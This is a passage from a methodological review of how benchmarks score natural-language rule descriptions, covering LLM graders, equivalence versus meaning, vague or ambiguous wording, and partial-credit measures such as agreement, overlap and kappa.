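| Bertolazzi and colleagues | 5 word categories | 12 models | None | One annotator, one guess per game | mostly 85–95% |

The type of rule probably explains part of the difference, but a rule's length doesn't predict its difficulty well. Category rules are the shortest, often a single word, yet many graders did worst on them. "Descending" has an exact definition that a model can apply to any guess. Comparing "artifact" with "man-made object" or "tool" depends on where each category ends, which people don't fully agree on. Text rules have sharper boundaries than categories, but they can combine several conditions, and a description may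 get only one of them wrong.

The notes on each rule probably helped too. Jhaveri and colleagues could write them because the study had only 40 rules. A benchmark with thousands of rules would need a model to draft the notes, and an error in a note could affect every verdict on that rule.

There is stronger evidence that the choice of grader matters. All 12 of Bertolazzi's models used the same prompt for the same kind of task, but their kappas ranged from poor to nearly perfect. Each model judged different guesses, so the comparison isn't exact, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

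In other tasks, the size of the grader made little difference. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, used a model to decide whether answers to questions matched the reference answers. They compared two versions of Qwen3, one with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 235 billion. The two differed in accuracy by only 1.4% on average. The smaller model was usually stricter, mainly rejecting correct answers with less obvious wording. Short factual answers, such as "Poland" for "the early Polish state", are easier to compare than rules, so a small grader may be adequate for them but not for rules.

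A language model that is fairly good at comparing single pairs of answers can give much less reliable results when a score depends on several comparisons. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a vision model the same question about an image five times, then had a language model count how many of the replies meant the same as a chosen one. Two people also counted the matches for 100 sets of replies and settled their differences by discussion. The model's count matched theirs exactly in 66% of cases and was within one in 91%. Each count requires comparing the chosen reply with four others. If each comparison were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, all four would be right in about 66% of cases (0.9^4). The grader's size again made little difference, as models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters both produced counts that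 had a correlation of about 0.80 with the human counts.

The reported figures also depend on who does the checking. In the radiation task described earlier, two people agreed on only 85% of short guesses about rocks, with a kappa of 0.70. The number-triple grader agreed with its checker on 99% of sampled announcements, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.98 in a sample split evenly between yes and no. It would be surprising if a model agreed with people so much better than people agree with each other, so the number rules may have been clearer or the sampled announcements easier. Seeing the grader's verdicts while labelling could also have raised agreement, and Jhaveri and colleagues do not say whether the author could see them. A second, independent checker would show how much two people disagree about the same announcements.

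### Which design choices help

Researchers can try to improve a grader by changing its prompt or how they collect its verdicts. The evidence on these choices is mostly indirect, because few of the studies changed either one alone.

Worked examples show the grader how strict to be. Sherburn and colleagues tried different numbers of them before reporting the result with 16. But Jhaveri and colleagues got closer agreement using notes on each rule and no worked examples. Notes address the rule at hand, whereas examples drawn at random may concern a different kind of rule. If the prompt does include examples, near misses are likely to teach the grader more than obviously wrong descriptions, and someone should check that each label is right.

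Asking the grader to reason before it answers seems unnecessary for simple rules. The number-triple grader replied with one word. Bertolazzi's oracles used little or no reasoning and had to give the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not change it. GPT-5.2-Chat still reached a kappa of 0.98. Reasoning is more likely to help when the grader has to work something out, such as whether "the middle number is the mean of the other two" allows 5, 7, 5.

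However, extra reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will find a second meaning. Saparina and Lapata asked GPT-5.4 to list the possible readings of ambiguous questions about databases and to answer each one. It covered all the intended answers for 8.4% of the questions with low reasoning effort and for 16.0% with high effort. A 4-billion-parameter model they trained for the task did so for 74.1%. A grader that reasons at length could still judge a description on the first reading it finds.

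Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helps only if the grader's errors vary. Llama-3.3-70B always chose its most probable answer in the number-triple study, so asking it again would have given the same verdict. Allowing some randomness lets the verdicts differ, but the majority will still repeat any mistake that the model usually makes. Nguyen and colleagues' results on image questions suggest a similar limit. When they took 11 replies from the vision model instead of 5, the accuracy of the language models that relied on those replies hardly changed on average, though it usually varied less from run to run.

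Swapping the order of the texts can reveal errors that voting hides. In one of Nguyen's examples, a person asked the vision model where "the jeans and the boots" were, and four of its five replies said the jeans were worn over the boots. When the person asked about "the boots and the jeans" instead, all five replies said the boots were worn over the jeans. The jeans and boots were actually side by side, so the majority was wrong both times.

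This is a single case from a different task, but swapping the texts is a good check for rule descriptions because equivalence doesn't depend on order. If the marker's verdict on equivalence changes after the swap, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. With five labels the test is stricter, since "narrower" should also become "broader". The check takes only one more call per description, and a person can review the cases that fail.

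Hiding the author should also make grading fairer. Bertolazzi's oracles judged each guess in a fresh conversation that contained only the guess and the hidden category, so the player's persuasive reasoning for a wrong guess could not affect the verdict. But each oracle was the same model as the player, and it may have favoured guesses that matched its own interpretation of the category.

Using one grader for all the players doesn't fully solve this problem. Llama-3.3-70B, the grader in the number-triple study, was also one of the players, and another player was a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. If the grader was more generous to these two, the audit would probably not have shown it, because it checked only 200 verdicts across 11 models, or about 18 each. One way to test for favouritism is to have a model from another company grade the same descriptions and see whether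 the Llama models' marks fall more than the other players' marks.

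## Whether giving the same answers is enough

Two rules can accept the same inputs and still express different ideas, and researchers disagree about whether this difference should affect marking. Comparing answers cannot detect the difference, but human raters and model graders can take it into account if instructed to.

### Same extension, different meaning

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about words. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) gives "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" as terms that may be coextensive (true of the same things) but differ in meaning. If every animal with a heart also has a kidney, sorting animals by either organ produces the same two groups, but it would still be wrong to explain the word "heart" by describing a kidney.

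In the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that the meaning of a term determines what it applies to in every possible situation, including ones that never arise. An animal could have a heart and no kidney, even if no such animal exists, so by this standard Quine's terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning.

Some pairs meet Carnap's standard but still seem to express different ideas. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" pick out the same figures in every possible situation, because a triangle with equal sides always has equal angles, and vice versa. Yet one term is about lengths and the other about angles, and a child could understand one without understanding the other. Berto and Nolan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), note that "2+2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both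 true in every possible situation but do not seem to mean the same thing. Philosophers call a distinction between two such claims hyperintensional.

On an ordinary deck with ranks from 1 to 13, the rules "even ranks" and "2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12" accept the same 24 cards. On a larger deck, "even ranks" would also accept a 14. A player who writes out the list may have noticed that the numbers are even or may have remembered which cards worked.

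### The case of "red cards only"

In the Eleusis benchmark, two different rules can become impossible to tell apart during a game. Louapre describes a game in which each card must have the same colour as the previous one and the first accepted card is red, so only red cards can follow. A player who guesses "red cards only" gets full credit, because the simulation that compares the rules starts from the cards on the table and never reaches a situation where they differ.

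Louapre argues that the guess is a valid inference from the evidence, so penalising it would be unfair. No card the player could try would reveal the difference. Suppose the player starts out thinking the two rules equally likely and knows that the first card always obeys the secret rule. A red first card is certain under "red cards only" but has an even chance under "same colour as the previous card". After seeing a red first card, the player should favour "red cards only" by two to one. If the marker insisted on the exact rule, a player who reasoned perfectly would be wrong in a third of such games and lose two points each time.

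The argument against accepting the guess "red cards only" is that it fails in a later game if the first card is black. The secret rule then accepts only black cards, so it disagrees with the guess about every card in the deck. Louapre's benchmark plays each rule three times with different deals. With a rule like this one, a model could get credit for "red cards only" in one round and "black cards only" in another without ever stating the secret rule.

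A model could still discover the rule under strict marking. Models can see their earlier wrong guesses, so a model that learned that "red cards only" was wrong would know that something besides redness mattered. It could then work out the real rule, although it would have lost two points for the wrong guess.

The procedure can also accept guesses that the fairness argument doesn't support. In another of Louapre's examples, each card must have a higher rank than the previous one. Once a king is on the table, no card is legal, so "no card is ever accepted" agrees with the secret rule on every later decision. But the accepted cards already on the table contradict that guess. A marker could catch such cases by also running both programs on the cards already played. "Red cards only" would pass this check, because every accepted card was red and every rejected one was black.

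The marker could also rerun the simulation from the start of a new game, once with a red first card and once with a black one. Reporting both results would show how many accepted guesses hold only for the game in which the player made them. This would take little extra work because both rules already exist as programs.

### Accepting any rule that fits the solver

Sherburn and colleagues faced a similar choice in ArticulateRules. They wanted to know whether models could describe their own behaviour, so they accepted a description that differed from the reference rule if it matched what the model did on a wide range of inputs, including adversarial ones.

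This policy makes sense because the reference rule describes the model only approximately. GPT-4 gave the reference answer for about 93% of adversarial inputs on the three kinds of rule it had learned best. A description that also matched its answers on the other 7% would describe GPT-4 more accurately than the reference rule does. For example, if a model treats "DOG" as "dog", then "contains 'dog' in capitals or lower case" describes its behaviour better than a reference rule that excludes capitals.

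Sherburn and colleagues never needed the policy in practice. They manually reviewed 200 descriptions by the original models and hundreds more by models they had trained further, and every description either stated the expected rule or contradicted the examples the model had seen. If the 200 descriptions are typical and the reviewers missed nothing, less than about 1.5% of the original models' descriptions are accurate alternatives to the expected rule.

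Stronger models may state alternative rules more often, since most models in ArticulateRules could rarely state any accurate rule. In the ConceptARC grid puzzles, about a fifth of o3's correct grids came with a correct but unintended rule. Those rules had to fit only a few demonstrations, whereas the models in ArticulateRules saw 64 examples, half of them adversarial. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but more varied examples should leave fewer alternative rules that fit.

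### Separating rules with new inputs

People who require only the same answers can reply that descriptions expressing different ideas usually give different answers once the domain is wide enough. For example, "even ranks" and the list of six ranks would give different answers for a 14 if one were added to the deck.

Sherburn and colleagues used new kinds of input to test whether a model had really learned a rule. They started with a version of GPT-3 that sorted ordinary texts perfectly under ten kinds of rule. They trained it on all but one of their adversarial changes to the texts, then tested it on the one they had left out. The model scored above 90% on all ten kinds of rule when the new change was an instruction planted in the text, on six when it was extra spaces inside words, and on only three when it was added formatting marks such as asterisks. These differences between the model's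 behaviour and the reference rules had not shown up on ordinary texts.

The same approach can expose shortcuts based on the colour numbers in the grid puzzles. Beger and colleagues describe a puzzle about "above" and "below" in which o3's rule was to start from "the largest non-zero colour" and recolour the cells above it. This worked because the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations. The numbers are only labels, so a marker could swap the two without changing the puzzle, and o3's rule would then start from the wrong colour. A random renumbering reverses the order of two colours half the time, so five renumberings would all miss the problem only about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

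When Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, they made a related change to many puzzles at once. GPT-5.2 solved fewer puzzles in every run, both on the original ARC set (ARC-AGI-1) and on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2:

| Puzzles | Run | Solved with digits | Solved with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% |
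| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |

A rule about the largest colour cannot work directly on symbols, because "?" is not larger than "!". But the unfamiliar symbols may have caused part of the drop, so shuffling the ten digits would be a better test. To score individual descriptions, a marker could apply each stated rule to the renumbered grids and check whether it still gives the right result.

However, the marker has to know which changes leave the intended rule intact. *TraceViT* (2026) recolours grid puzzles to make training data more varied, but some colours are part of the rule, such as the grey of a line that serves as an axis. Of 500 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 80 allow no recolouring and 324 need at least one colour to stay fixed. Automatic checks helped to find these colours, but treating every colour mentioned in a puzzle's program as essential was too strict, and checking only that the recoloured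 puzzle was consistent missed some essential colours. Someone who understands the puzzle therefore has to decide which colours matter, so widening the domain still requires some judgement about the intended idea.

A wider domain can reveal that the reference rule is ambiguous. Suppose an experimenter writes "even ranks" in the instructions for markers but lists the six even ranks of an ordinary deck in the code. The instructions and the code agree on an ordinary deck but conflict on a card of rank 14. The experimenter would have to decide which is the real rule before using the larger deck.

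### When no input can separate two rules

Widening the domain can separate the rules even in a version of the triangle example. The rules "all sides are equal" and "all angles are equal" accept the same triangles, but if the game also includes four-sided figures, a long rectangle fits only the rule about angles. Some other pairs of rules give the same answer on every possible input.

One such pair comes from the student in Wason's study who guessed that the middle number was the mean of the other two, learned that this was wrong, and later announced the same rule in new words. For numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, the first guess is *b* = (*a* + *c*)/2 and the later one is *c* = *b* + (*b* − *a*). Both rearrange to 2*b* = *a* + *c*, so the same triples satisfy both, even if fractions and negative numbers are allowed. Anyone who wants to distinguish these descriptions has to explain what a marker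 would lose by treating them as the same.

Giving the same answers is enough if the marker only wants to know which triples conform. Some philosophers would go further and say that both formulas describe the same fact about a triple. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Hyperintensionality* describes the view that two facts are the same if neither could hold without the other, and separates this view about the world from a corresponding view about language. A person could therefore accept that the formulas describe the same fact and still think that the two sentences differ in meaning. That difference matters to a marker only if the mark is for the sentence rather than the rule.

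A marker who records both of the student's guesses as the same rule may lose information about the student. The record will show that the student repeated a rejected guess, but not that the student apparently thought it was new.

Equivalent descriptions can also affect readers differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychological studies show that people are more inclined to expect success when told they have a 40% chance of succeeding than when told they have a 60% chance of failing. These studies are about chances rather than rules, but readers might similarly find one version of a rule easier to apply than another. Two equivalent descriptions could then get different agreement rates when readers apply them to sampled inputs, even though a comparison of programs would find no difference.

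Requiring the same idea is also hard to apply, because nobody has an exact test for it. A marker who insisted that both descriptions use the same concepts in the same way would reject many ordinary paraphrases. "Each number is larger than the one before" compares neighbours, while "the numbers are in increasing order" describes the whole triple, yet few people would call these different ideas. Human raters can allow for such differences but sometimes disagree about how much to allow.

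### Choosing a standard to fit the purpose

The right standard depends on what the score is for. If a description only has to predict what happens in the same setting, giving the same answers in that setting is enough. A player who believes "red cards only" will predict every decision correctly for the rest of that game. Marking the guess as wrong would make the score a worse measure of how well the player predicts.

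A description that has to work in a new setting should be tested there. For Eleusis, the test should include games that start with a black card. For a model's account of its own behaviour, it should include the kinds of input the model will receive later. If a marker can produce such inputs, testing the description on them is more reliable than judging whether its idea sounds right. Otherwise, a rater's judgement is useful evidence. For instance, a rater who sees that a rule depends on arbitrary numbers for colours can predict that it will fail when those numbers change.

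Matching answers are not enough if the aim is to find out what the solver had in mind, as it was in the ConceptARC study. Teachers face a similar problem. 3:16 AM's *Note on Williamson and Fine on Hyperintensionality and Education* discusses whether two students who give the same correct answers have necessarily learned the same thing.

The wording of a description may not settle the matter either. A player who writes "red cards only" may never have considered the previous card, or considered it and chosen the simpler rule. The experimenter could ask what would have happened if the first card had been black. A player who answers "then only black cards could follow" has at least thought of the secret rule or can work it out. A player who answers "the first card couldn't have been black" probably believes that only red cards are ever allowed. The experimenter should ask this only after recording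 the player's guess, because the question could suggest the secret rule.

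## What to do when a description is vague or incomplete

A marker can check whether two rules give the same answers only if both rules give an answer for every input. Code normally does, but many descriptions in ordinary words don't cover every input, so the marker needs a policy for the rest.

### Incomplete, ambiguous and vague wording

The description "contains the word 'dog'" is incomplete because it leaves out whether "DOG" counts. It has two exact readings, one case-sensitive and one case-insensitive.

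An ambiguous description has several possible meanings. As a rule for two-card hands, "two red cards or face cards" could mean that both cards are red or both are face cards, or it could mean that each card is either red or a face card. A red 4 with a black king fits only the second reading. Of the 1,326 possible hands, the first reading accepts 376 and the second 496. Saparina and Lapata discuss a similar request, for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. Such sentences usually have few readings. In one set of database questions that Saparina and Lapata used, the ambiguous questions had 2.3 answers on average and at most three.

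A vague description has borderline cases. If the rule is "mostly large numbers" and the numbers run from 1 to 10, then 9 is clearly large and 2 clearly isn't, but 6 might or might not count as large.

Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, illustrates the difference with invented words for numbers. Suppose a word is defined only as applying to numbers above 15 and not to numbers below 13. The word is vague because its definition doesn't settle whether it applies to 13, 14 or 15. A word with two definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", is ambiguous, and the definitions disagree only about 15. A word that simply means "above 15" is neither vague nor ambiguous, although it covers infinitely many numbers. Markers should remember this last case, because a broad description such as "at least one number is even" can look vague even though it settles whether each triple fits the rule.

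If the marker can ask the player what they meant, it matters whether the description is ambiguous or vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, speakers can resolve an ambiguity by naming the sense they intended, but they cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. A player who wrote "two red cards or face cards" can probably say which reading they meant, but one who wrote "large" may have to invent a boundary on the spot, and the marker would then be scoring a new rule.

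### Three ways to score unclear wording

One option is to check every reasonable reading of the description against the reference rule. The description matches if all its readings do, fails if none does, and is otherwise undecided. This adapts supervaluation, an approach Fine defended, in which a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, and false if it is false on all of them. For example, "Either 6 is large or it isn't" is true wherever the boundary for "large" falls, but "6 is large" depends on the boundary, so it is neither true nor false. Fine later proposed a different account of vagueness, but markers can use supervaluation for scoring without accepting it as a theory of meaning.

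A vague description can pass only if all its readings accept the same inputs in the domain, because each reading must match the same exact reference rule.

Supervaluation is more useful when the reference rule is also vague. If the reference is "mostly large numbers" and a player writes "at most one of the three numbers isn't large", the two accept the same triples whatever cutoff the marker chooses for "large", as long as it is the same for both.

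A second option is to give each input a degree of membership between 0 and 1, then compare the degrees with the reference rule's answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a way to obtain degrees by treating the boundary as variable and calculating the chance that an input passes it. If the boundary for "tall" is normally distributed around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 180 cm is tall to degree 0.5 and a man of 185 cm to degree 0.84. A variable boundary fits how people use such words, since they disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, about whether an elevator is a vehicle.

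Fine's objection is that degrees lose the logical connections between statements. A smallish blob on the border between pink and red cannot be both pink and red, but it could be both pink and small. If "pink", "red" and "small" each apply to degree 0.5, a method that calculates only from the degrees must give both combinations the same result. A marker who compares degrees has a similar problem. If 6 is large to degree 0.5, then "the first number is large" and "the first number is not large" are both true to degree 0.5 for any triple that starts with 6, so these opposite descriptions would agree perfectly. Other triples would reveal the difference, but the borderline ones would still raise the agreement score.

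The third option is to mark a description wrong if it leaves the answers for the tested inputs unclear. This encourages players to write clearly, and the marker doesn't have to decide how much credit an unclear answer deserves. However, it can penalise players for omitting details they had no way to discover. A player who has seen only lower-case texts can't tell whether capitals matter, so "contains the word 'dog'" is as complete a description as the evidence supports. The penalty is fairer when the examples show the missing detail, as they did when Sherburn and colleagues included words in capitals, or when the instructions ask players to cover it.

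### "Mostly large numbers" as a worked example

If "mostly" means "at least two of the three", the number of triples that fit the description, out of the 1,000 triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10, depends on what "large" means. If "large" means above 5, five of the ten numbers are large. Then 3 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 375 triples have exactly two large numbers and 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 have three, so 500 fit. If "large" means above 6, only four numbers are large, and 3 × 4 × 4 × 6 + 4 × 4 × 4 = 352 triples fit.

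Every triple that fits the narrower reading also fits the broader one, so 352 triples fit both, 500 fit neither, and 148, such as (6, 9, 2), fit only the broader one. If the marker considers the readings equally likely, those 148 triples have a degree of 0.5, the 352 have a degree of 1, and the 500 have a degree of 0.

The table compares the description with three exact reference rules. The degree score is 100% minus the average difference between the description's degree and the reference rule's answer, which counts as 1 or 0.

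| Reference rule | Considering both readings | Degree score | Triples right if unsettled ones count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two numbers above 5 | undecided | 92.6% | 85.2% |
| At least two numbers above 6 | undecided | 92.6% | 85.2% |
| At least two numbers above 7 | no match | 79.0% | 71.6% |

A marker who counts unsettled triples against the writer and wants a single verdict would mark the description wrong in all three rows. But that verdict depends on which triples the marker tests. A random sample of ten would miss all 148 unsettled triples about 20% of the time (0.852^10), and the description would then get a perfect score against the first two references.

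The other results depend on which readings the marker considers reasonable. If "above 7" is also a fair reading of "large", the verdict in the last row changes from "no match" to "undecided". If all three readings are equally likely, the degree score in the first row falls from 92.6% to 85.6%. The marker should list the readings before seeing the players' scores. The line between reasonable and unreasonable readings is still vague, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

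The result also depends on the domain. If the game never used the number 6, "above 5" and "above 6" would accept the same triples. If those were the description's only two readings, it would fully match either of the first two references under all three treatments.

The marker also has to decide how much credit to give an undecided verdict. Suppose it gets half a mark, and a player thinks the boundary is equally likely to be above 5, above 6 or above 7. Naming one of them gets a third of a mark on average, while writing "large" always gets half a mark. Accepting a description whenever any reading matches would reward vagueness even more, because the vaguest descriptions would match the most rules. The marker could instead divide one mark by the number of readings.

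### Players who think in probabilities

Some unclear descriptions may accurately report an uncertain belief. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* tested this idea with a Zendo-style game. Players saw one scene that followed a hidden rule, built seven of their own and learned whether each followed it. They then judged eight new scenes, half of which followed the rule. The researchers compared the players' results with those of a computer model that used a language model to propose rules in words and revised them after each experiment.

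One version of the model proposed exact rules, and the other proposed "fuzzy" rules, each with one error rate for scenes that fitted the rule but failed and another for scenes that didn't fit but passed. The exact version played better, averaging 6.55 out of 8, compared with 5.35 for the fuzzy version and 5.26 for people.

The fuzzy version also made mistakes more like people's. It explained 57% of the variation in human accuracy across ten rules and two kinds of scene (those that followed the rule and those that didn't), compared with 10% for exact rules. It explained 35% of the variation in individual judgements. The log-likelihood of people's answers, which is closer to zero when a model predicts them better, was −1,479 with fuzzy rules and −5,210 with exact ones. Part of that gap is probably due to overconfidence, since a model that is nearly certain of an answer is penalized heavily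 each time a person gives the other one. Updating after each experiment also mattered, since the fit to human accuracy fell to 5% when the model with fuzzy rules considered all the evidence at once.

These results support allowing for probabilistic beliefs, but they don't show that people's rules had vague boundaries. In this model, a fuzzy rule such as "all the blocks are red" still divides scenes sharply into those that fit and those that don't, but it predicts the outcome imperfectly. Players may also simply have been unsure which exact rule was correct. In addition, the study compared judgements of scenes, not written descriptions.

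Words like "mostly" can be ambiguous as well as vague. "Mostly red" could mean that more than half of the blocks in a scene are red, which is an exact rule, or that scenes with red blocks usually pass. The researchers used "the majority of blocks is red" as an extra hidden rule, and both people and the model learned it 30 to 40% of the time. The formal language from Bramley and colleagues' earlier study could not express this rule, so a translator restricted to that language would have had to substitute a different one. If the player means "usually", a marker can naturally score the answer by degree. For example, a belief that red scenes pass 80% of the time gives each red scene a degree of 0.8.

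### Measuring ambiguity by translating repeatedly

Before applying these policies, a marker must notice that a description is unclear. Programming researchers often test for this by having a language model turn one description into code several times, with some randomness, and comparing the resulting programs. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) groups programs that behave alike and treats more than one group as a sign of ambiguity. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also measures how far apart the groups are. That would be useful for rules, because a disagreement only on ties matters less than one on half the possible inputs.

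*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar measure for written rules that AI systems must follow. It uses entropy to measure how much a set of "reasonable interpreters" disagrees about a case. Entropy is zero if they all agree and one bit if they split evenly between yes and no. If interpreters split evenly between the two readings of "mostly large numbers", each of the 148 disputed triples has an entropy of one bit, and the average over the domain is 0.148 bits.

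Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, checked 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines. A Claude model translated each requirement into logic five times, and a program called a solver compared the versions. The solver considers all possible values rather than a sample, and returns a specific case on which two versions differ. In one example, the versions differed on whether a temperature range included its endpoints, 33°C and 40°C. The procedure flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (19%). After a model rewrote those 12, the translations of each one agreed. A marker should not rewrite a player's description like this, because the score would then be for the model's wording. But the disputed cases would make good follow-up questions, such as "Does 6, 9, 2 fit your rule?"

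However, repeated translation misses many problems. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave three language models short programming exercises whose descriptions had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote ten programs per exercise. Depending on the model and the type of fault, all ten programs behaved alike on 50 to 73% of the exercises. On 23 to 55% of the altered exercises, all ten behaved alike but incorrectly, compared with roughly one in ten of the originals.

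One of the original exercises was unclear. It asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's tests required the largest whole number. Ten matching translations would have wrongly suggested that the description had only one reading.

Sampling more translations helps, but slowly. A marker needs about 300 translations for a 95% chance of finding a reading that the translator chooses 1% of the time. Rare errors in a sample of inputs are just as hard to catch.

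Matching translations can also reflect the translators' shared habits. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) had three AI implementers convert 75 pieces of database code with and without a detailed specification. The implementers agreed on 83.8% of decisions with the specification and 83.1% without it, so nearly all of their agreement would have occurred anyway.

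Changing the translator's task can reveal interpretations that repeating the same task misses. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model repeatedly translated a programming task into two formal languages. Translations within each language mostly agreed, but the most common translations in the two languages handled an empty word differently. This is only one case, but checking with a second language takes little effort.

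A clear description can also be wrongly called ambiguous. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) points out that the number of distinct programs reflects the model's uncertainty. A weak translator may produce several different programs from a clear sentence, so a person should check whether each program is a fair reading before the marker calls the description ambiguous.

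### How each method hides unclear wording

All four ways of judging descriptions can turn unclear wording into a definite score without anyone noticing. With executable translation, the program doesn't show which other readings the translator could have chosen. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), a benchmark based on Zendo, has a language model translate each guess into a formal language, then checks whether the result is identical to the reference formula once both are in a standard form. A vague guess such as "mostly red pieces" is therefore compared as a single exact condition.

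A reader who applies a vague description to sampled inputs has to guess on some of them. If the reader must answer yes or no for 6, 9, 2, the label doesn't show whether the answer was a guess. To address this, *Program-as-Weights* (2026) had annotators first judge whether a task description was ambiguous and write an answer only if it wasn't. They judged 98 of 100 descriptions unambiguous, but only 92 of their answers matched the reference. In about six cases, an annotator saw no ambiguity but gave a different answer from the reference. Some of these may be mistakes, but others may be due to a second reading of the description that the annotator didn't notice. Giving each input to several readers would help, because inputs on which they disagree are likely to be borderline.

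Human raters tend to interpret descriptions charitably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "non-toxic ant poison", which people understand as safe for humans and deadly for ants, although the phrase looks contradictory. This helps in conversation, but it can lead raters to fill in details that a player left out. A category for unclear answers, like the one the ConceptARC raters used, lets them mark the description as unclear instead.

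A model grader may use the reference rule to interpret the candidate description. If the reference is "at least two numbers are above 5", the grader can easily interpret "large" as above 5 and accept "mostly large numbers". A marker can test for this by giving the grader the same description with a different reference, "at least two numbers are above 6". No exact rule is equivalent to both references, so a grader that accepts the description both times is changing its interpretation to fit the reference.

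To prevent this, the marker can have a model list the description's readings before giving it the reference, then compare each reading with the reference separately. Saparina and Lapata trained a model to list readings this way, with an answer for each. They rewarded it for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous questions and penalised it for giving extra answers to clear ones. Marking needs the penalty as well as the reward, because a model that produces far-fetched readings would make almost every description undecided.

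## How to score a description that is partly right

A clear description can still be only partly right. If the rule is "strictly increasing", the description "never decreasing" accepts every triple that fits the rule, but it also accepts triples with ties. A marker who checks only for equivalence gives it no credit, the same as "strictly decreasing", which is wrong about every increasing triple. A graded score can distinguish the two descriptions. The marker can calculate one by comparing the inputs that the rule and the description accept, or ask a grader how much of the rule the description contains.

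### The case for all-or-nothing scoring

Two rules are equivalent only if they accept exactly the same inputs, so a single counterexample shows that they differ. The grader that Jhaveri and colleagues used gives only a yes or no, and must reject a rule that is even slightly too broad or too narrow. The resulting score is easy to interpret because it is the share of games in which the player stated the right rule.

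A nearly correct description can also fail in the cases where the rule matters. In one type of rule in Zheng and colleagues' text adventure, the guardian's class determines which size of weapon defeats it, unless its role is "chirurgeon", when only a "great" weapon works. There are three classes and three roles, so a player who misses the exception still chooses correctly for six of the nine combinations but loses to every chirurgeon.

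Graded scores can be high even when few descriptions are completely right. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, GPT-4 saw objects labelled according to whether an invented word such as "wudsy" applied to them, and repeatedly stated the rule it had inferred. For 34 rules built from "and", "or" and "not", its stated rules fitted an average of 90.1% of the labels it had seen, but only 44.1% of its final rules fitted all of them, which was the study's test of equivalence. Another 78 rules involved comparisons between objects, such as "same shape as a yellow object". For a sample of these, the average fit was 76.6%, but none of GPT-4's 78 final rules was equivalent to the right one.

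### The case for partial credit

The last result also shows that strict scoring can hide progress. If every description scores zero, researchers can't tell whether a new model or prompt has brought the descriptions closer to the rules. A graded score can show this long before any description is completely right.

Researchers who recover scientific laws from data have the same problem. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues criticise a benchmark that reports the percentage of equations recovered exactly, because an equation with one wrong term counts the same as one that doesn't match at all. They also warn against relying on prediction error alone, since a complicated equation can predict well and still differ from the true law.

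These arguments are compatible because the strict score measures how often players found the rule, while the graded score measures how close they came to it. The harder problem is choosing a graded score that measures closeness sensibly.

### Agreement rate and overlap score

When both rules reject an input, the agreement rate counts it as a match, but the overlap score ignores it. The overlap score is the number of inputs that both rules accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. The table gives both scores for the earlier candidates, counted over all 1,000 triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10. The reference rule, "strictly increasing", accepts 120 of them.

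| Candidate description | Relation to the reference rule | Agreement rate | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| even numbers rising by two | narrower | 88.3% | 2.5% |
| never decreasing | broader | 90.0% | 54.5% |
| the last number is 10 | overlapping | 85.2% | 19.6% |
| strictly decreasing | disjoint | 76.0% | 0% |
| no triple fits | accepts nothing | 88.0% | 0% |

The agreement rates are all high and close together because most triples fit neither rule. "No triple fits" contains no information about the rule, yet it scores 88.0%, higher than "the last number is 10" and almost as high as "even numbers rising by two". Its overlap score is zero, and the overlap score also separates the other candidates much more clearly.

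This problem affects published scores. The "wudsy" objects came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes, which makes 27 kinds. When the rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4's final description was "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels GPT-4 had seen. But only three of the 27 kinds are blue circles, so "nothing is wudsy" would be right about 24 of them, or 89%. The overlap score for GPT-4's description is 20%, because five kinds fit at least one of the two rules and one of those, the large blue circle, fits both.

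Neither the agreement rate nor the overlap score is reliable for comparing descriptions of different rules. Another rule accepted blue circles and anything that was neither blue nor a circle, and GPT-4 described it as "green or a triangle". Over the 27 kinds of object, this description has an agreement rate of 56% and an overlap score of 43%. Its agreement rate is much worse than that of "large and blue" but its overlap score is much better, mainly because this rule accepts 15 kinds and the earlier rule accepts three. One remedy is to treat the rule and its description as two raters and calculate kappa, which corrects for how many inputs each accepts. Kappa is 0.25 for "large and blue", 0.10 for "green or a triangle", and 0 for any description that accepts nothing.

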